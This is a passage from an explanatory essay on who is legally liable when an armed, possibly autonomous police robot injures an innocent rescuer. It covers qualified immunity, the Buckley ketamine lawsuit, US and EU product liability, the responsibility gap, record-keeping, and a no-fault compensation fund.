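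Negligence is easier to prove, because it requires only carelessness that caused the injury. The claim against the operator is weak if he had only a few seconds to decide and a poor picture. The claim against the city is stronger if officials never tested the robot on scenes in which a bystander fights back. Isaacs and colleagues would sometimes hold police liable for where they deploy a robot, even if the maker is responsible for the fault. Their example is the nearly 400-pound Knightscope robot that patrolled the Times Square subway station, a crowded place with narrow platforms and deep tracks.

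However, many American states protect governments from lawsuits over policy decisions or cap the damages, and a city could argue that buying a robot was a policy decision. A shopping centre has no such protection. The rescuer might therefore recover more money from a private owner than from the police for the same injury.

### Qualified immunity

Section 1983, a federal law, lets Americans sue officials for violating their constitutional rights, but carelessness isn't enough. The rescuer would have to show that the force was unreasonable under the test for police officers, and the operator could reply that anyone looking at his screen would have made the same mistake.

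Even if the force was unreasonable, the operator could invoke *qualified immunity*. This rule shields officials from damages unless they violated a right that was "clearly established" at the time. In practice, the injured person usually has to find an earlier ruling on very similar facts. Isaacs and colleagues describe a man who sued after police released a dog on him while he was sitting with his arms raised. A court had already ruled against releasing a dog on someone lying down, but the judges decided that the earlier ruling hadn't clearly established the rights of someone sitting.

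If sitting instead of lying down can decide a case, the defence in a robot case has many more differences to point to. The operator's lawyer could argue that no earlier ruling involved a remote operator, a software label or a weapon on wheels, and a later software update might add another. Courts may also grant immunity without deciding whether the conduct was unlawful, in which case the next person the robot injures has no precedent to rely on either.

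Supporters of qualified immunity say officials need room for reasonable mistakes, or fear of lawsuits will stop them from acting. That is a fair argument for protecting the operator, but like the allowance for split-second errors, it hardly applies to officials who spent months choosing the robot.

Qualified immunity doesn't protect the city itself. A city is liable if its official policy caused a violation of someone's rights, and a programme of armed robots with written rules is clearly a policy. But the rescuer still has to prove the violation. If the robot was autonomous, the city might argue that it violated no rights, because the Constitution's ban on unreasonable seizures covers physical force applied "with intent to restrain", and no human intended to restrain this man. The rescuer could reply that officials deployed the robot to restrain whomever its software selected. The reply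 seems stronger to a layperson, but a court would have to decide.

### The Buckley lawsuit

The closest real case involves paramedics and ketamine instead of a robot. In December 2017 a friend of Brittany Buckley asked police to check on her, because she had been drinking for two days and had threatened to harm herself. The police called an ambulance. Paramedics and officers handcuffed her and strapped her to a stretcher at the shoulders, hips, thighs and ankles. The paramedics then injected her with ketamine over her objections. She developed severe breathing problems and needed a breathing tube until the next day. She later learned she had been part of one of the Hennepin drug studies.

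Buckley sued the paramedics, the doctors who ran the study and the county. The U.S. Court of Appeals for the Eighth Circuit, in *Brittany J. Buckley v. Hennepin County* (2021), upheld the dismissal of all her federal claims before any trial. The claims failed for different reasons:

- The majority found that the paramedics had acted reasonably as medical responders. Whether she needed a sedative, and which one, was a question for a malpractice suit under state law.
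- The doctors had designed and supervised the study but took no part in her treatment, so they had qualified immunity at the very least.
- The county wasn't liable for its policy, because the paramedics hadn't violated her rights.

Elliott and Wilson say the lawsuit was dismissed because of qualified immunity, but the majority relied on immunity only for the doctors. Judge Gruender relied on it more in a separate opinion. He thought it was unreasonable, and so a violation of the woman's rights, to sedate her when she was tied down, almost unconscious and, by her account, not resisting. He still voted against her excessive-force claim because she hadn't pointed to any earlier decision that resembled her case.

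The ruling about the doctors may be the most worrying one for the rescuer. Like the commander and the officials who chose the robot, the doctors made the important decisions long before the injury and were elsewhere when it happened. A robot programme could include many such people and only one operator who was watching.

The rescuer's case is stronger than Buckley's in other respects. The majority treated her sedation as an attempt to help her, whereas nobody could claim that the robot shocked the rescuer for his own good. A city might call a sedative dart medical treatment, but that would be hard to believe of a dart meant to stop an attacker. John Powell's lawsuit is closer to the mistaken identity in the station. He claimed that Minneapolis police mistook him for someone else in 2015 and told paramedics to sedate him with ketamine, which put him in intensive care.

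The same court doesn't always side with officials. In February 2026 the Eighth Circuit again refused immunity to Benjamin Bauer, an officer who had shot a man with a chemical-filled projectile from five to ten feet away. A robot could fire the same kind of projectile, and a judge might decide that it doesn't matter whether a robot or an officer fired it. Bauer has asked the Supreme Court to hear the case, arguing in *Bauer v. Marks* (2026) that the law has to be clearly established more specifically. If he wins, claims involving new weapons will become even harder to win.

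### Product liability in the United States and the European Union

A claim against the maker avoids qualified immunity and doesn't depend on whether the operator acted reasonably. In the United States, product liability is mostly state law. The rescuer would usually have to prove that the robot was defective, often by showing that a safer design was feasible, such as software that tracks who struck first. Courts have disagreed about whether software on its own counts as a product, which affects the claim against the model supplier.

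Isaacs and colleagues discuss a useful proposal for courts to presume that the maker is at fault when a robot injures someone who wasn't careless. The maker could use the robot's own data to prove otherwise. Isaacs and colleagues also suggest that makers could be liable for failing to add a safety lock after a pattern of harmful use emerges.

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, as published by the Council of the European Union, treats software as a product whether it runs on the robot or in a data centre, and the injured person doesn't have to prove that anyone was careless.

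| Question | United States | EU directive |
|---|---|---|
| Is the AI model a product? | Disputed | Yes, if its supplier provides it commercially |
| Who has to prove the defect? | Usually the rescuer | The rescuer, but a court may have to presume it |
| Does the operator's mistake reduce what the maker owes? | In many states it can | No, if a defect also caused the injury |
| Who answers for behaviour the software learned later? | Depends on the state and the facts | The maker, while it controls the software |
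| Does it cover the police? | No, other laws do | Usually not, so national law applies |

Under the directive, the rescuer could claim the full amount from either the robot's maker or the supplier of a defective AI model, and leave them to divide the cost. A warning in the manual to "always check the target" wouldn't excuse the maker of an otherwise defective robot. The maker also couldn't use its contract with the city to limit what it owes the rescuer.

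If the rescuer's claim is plausible, the court must order the maker to disclose relevant evidence, and must presume a defect if the maker refuses. The court must also presume a defect if the rescuer shows that one is likely but technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove. The maker can rebut either presumption.

Some of the provisions fit the robot surprisingly well. A product that becomes unsafe when it loses its internet connection may be defective, and this could apply to a robot that fires unless an operator vetoes it, because a lost connection could block the veto. When a product's purpose is to prevent harm, failing to do so also counts towards a finding of defect, so the stabbed woman might have a claim because the robot stopped the wrong man. Makers are therefore under pressure to avoid both errors, but software that misses fewer attackers will usually hit more innocent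 people.

A city could become liable as a manufacturer if it substantially modified the robot, for example by adding a weapon to an unarmed patrol model. Police might dispute this, because the directive covers only products supplied or put into service as part of a commercial activity.

The rescuer could still lose. A product is defective if it is less safe than the public is entitled to expect, and nobody has settled how often the public should expect a robot to target the wrong person in a fight. If the maker showed that its robot made this mistake in one fight in 300 and police officers made it in one in 50, a court might find no defect.

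#### When the directive applies

The directive covers products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026, so a robot sold earlier falls under the old rules from 1985. Jones Day's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive* notes that a substantial modification or update could bring an older product under the new rules. In early November 2026, only Hungary and Croatia had finished passing the necessary national laws, according to Eversheds Sutherland's *Same Rules; Different Routes* (2026). An injured person generally can't enforce a directive against a private company until national law includes it. The Finnish and Swedish versions drop the word "excessive" from the rule on difficulties of proof, which should make the rule easier to use.

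The rescuer would rely on national law for claims against police. The European Commission withdrew a separate proposal on AI liability in 2025. Britain is outside the directive, but its Law Commission proposed in October 2026 to treat software and AI systems as products there too, according to Legal 500's *Your Software Is About To Become A “Product”* (2026).

### The responsibility gap

A court can make a company pay without deciding that anyone deserves blame. Some philosophers think that sometimes nobody deserves blame for what an autonomous machine does. Andreas Matthias named this the *responsibility gap* in a 2004 paper. He argued that people are responsible for what a machine does only if they have enough control over it. A machine that learns from data follows rules that no human wrote and that its maker may not be able to predict, so nobody has enough control over some of its actions.

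Robert Sparrow applied a similar argument to war in *Killer Robots* (2007). The programmers can say that they warned the army that the machine was unpredictable. The commander didn't choose the target, and it makes no sense to punish the machine. Sparrow concluded that using such weapons is unethical, because someone must be responsible for deaths in war.

The argument is fairly weak when an operator has to approve each shot, since he could have refused to shoot the rescuer. It is much stronger for an autonomous robot, because the programmers never wrote a rule to shoot people who help victims, the commander was asleep at home, and nobody could have predicted that the software would target the rescuer.

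The usual reply is that somebody still chose to deploy the robot. In the earlier example of a robot whose operators wrongly approved 5% of false alarms, the station could expect it to hit about 18 innocent people in ten years. An official who has read that estimate and signs the order knows that somebody will probably be hurt, even without knowing who. That seems enough to make the official responsible. A company that knowingly sells cars with unreliable brakes can't escape blame by saying that it didn't know which drivers would crash.

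The reply works less well if everyone was careful. If the tests were thorough, the error rate was very low and the council had good reasons to approve the robot, perhaps nobody did anything wrong, even though the rescuer has brain damage. But a careful ambulance driver can also hit a pedestrian, and few people conclude that cities shouldn't have ambulances. The pedestrian needs money and an explanation more than somebody to punish.

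Deborah Johnson, a philosopher of technology, argued in 2015 that a responsibility gap isn't inevitable, because people can decide who is responsible for what while they develop a technology. A city could assign duties before the robot's first patrol. The contract might make the maker responsible for misidentification and a named commander responsible for the rules and staffing. If the robot then shot the rescuer, investigators would know whom to question first. But the city might assign responsibility to someone who couldn't prevent the mistake.

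### Blame on the operator

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish examined accidents such as the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant and the crash of Air France Flight 447. She found that blame tended to fall on the nearest human operators, even though they had limited control over what happened. They absorbed the blame as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash, but they protected the technology rather than a person. Her evidence is case histories, so it can't show how often this happens.

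In 2018 a self-driving Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Prosecutors found no basis for charging Uber, but charged the safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, who pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. Federal investigators found that her phone had distracted her. They also listed Uber's inadequate safety procedures and poor oversight of its drivers as contributing factors, for which nobody faced criminal charges.

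The station's operator is in a similar position. The log records his name and the second he pressed "approve", while the decision to give him too many stations may be hard to find in the previous year's budget. He would be even worse off with a two-second veto, because the city could say he failed to stop the robot when he never had a real chance to. His employer would probably pay any damages, since American police officers rarely pay their own, but he could still lose his job and his reputation.

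Isaacs and colleagues propose that police should bear more liability as their robots become more autonomous. With self-driving cars, by contrast, liability tends to move from the driver to the maker. They argue that police robots are different because there is no evidence that robots judge human behaviour better than officers do, so the law should discourage police from handing those judgements to robots. The proposal would also stop a city from reducing its liability by removing the operator. It would work best if the liability fell on the police department rather than on the employee closest to the incident.

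### Records and investigations

Buckley's case shows how much can depend on records. The ambulance report said that she had tried to kick, bite and head-butt the paramedics, and she said that the report was false. A robot could settle many such disputes if it kept the right data:

- unedited video and sound from the robot and the station's cameras, starting before the alarm
- the model version, the thresholds and the name of anyone who changed them
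- each person the software tracked, with its scores and its proposed target
- a recording of the operator's screen and the time of every button press
- when the weapon fired, whom it hit and how long the shock lasted

The robot's owner has a motive to alter these records. One safeguard is to give each log entry a *hash*, a short code calculated from its contents and the previous entry's hash, so that changing one entry changes every later hash. The owner could still recalculate them all, so the robot should regularly send the latest hash to an outside body, such as a court or an inspector. This makes changes detectable, but it doesn't stop the owner from switching off the camera.

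Investigators won't be able to tell from the logs alone why the software targeted the rescuer. They would need to run the same version of the model on the same video, then rerun it with one detail changed at a time, such as the knife removed or his skin colour altered. They can't do this if the supplier has replaced or deleted the old model, so a purchase contract should require the supplier to keep every version that has run on an armed robot.

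The EU directive gives makers a reason to cooperate, because a court must presume a defect if a robot lacks legally required logging equipment. A logging requirement that is only in the city's contract wouldn't trigger this presumption. Isaacs and colleagues suggest recording entire deployments but, to limit surveillance, deleting the video after a set period unless it relates to an investigation. They would also require police to release certain videos, such as those showing the use of force.

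The investigators should be independent of the police and the robot's maker. In the Hennepin case, the hospital system paid for the investigations that cleared it. In Europe, independence is partly a legal duty, since governments must effectively investigate deaths their agents may have caused. In the Moscow theatre case, the European Court of Human Rights also ruled against Russia for failing to investigate the rescue properly.

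Public reports should cover near misses as well as injuries. If operators had already refused 30 of the software's proposals to shoot people who were helping victims, the rescuer's injury would look much less like bad luck. Without those figures, he and the council might never learn that the software kept making the same mistake.

### Compensation without proof of fault

The rescuer may need expensive care long before a court decides who was to blame, if it ever does. Isaacs and colleagues suggest a fund modelled on the American programme for people injured by vaccines. That programme pays without proof of fault, and a tax on vaccines finances it. Makers and buyers of police robots would pay into the new fund, and regulators would set the charge for each product based on its safety features and past claims. Qualified immunity wouldn't apply, because the injured person would claim against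 the fund, not an official.

The fund would mainly have to decide whether the injured person was innocent and how badly the robot had hurt him. It could deduct any damages he later won in court, so that nobody paid him twice. The EU directive also allows countries to set up compensation schemes, preferably not funded by taxes, for victims of defective products who can't get money from anyone liable.

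A city might treat the payments as a fee for hitting innocent people and stop trying to avoid hitting them. Charges that rise with each successful claim would reduce this risk. The fund would still need independent investigations, because without them it could pay for the same mistake repeatedly while nobody corrected it.

If the fund paid $10,000 to every innocent person hit and another $1 million for each serious injury, it would pay out about $55,000 a year for one station in the earlier example, where about 18 people are hit and 0.4 seriously injured in ten years. That would add roughly 18% to a robot programme costing $300,000 a year. With ten times as many false alarms, the fund would pay out nearly $550,000 a year, more than the programme itself costs.
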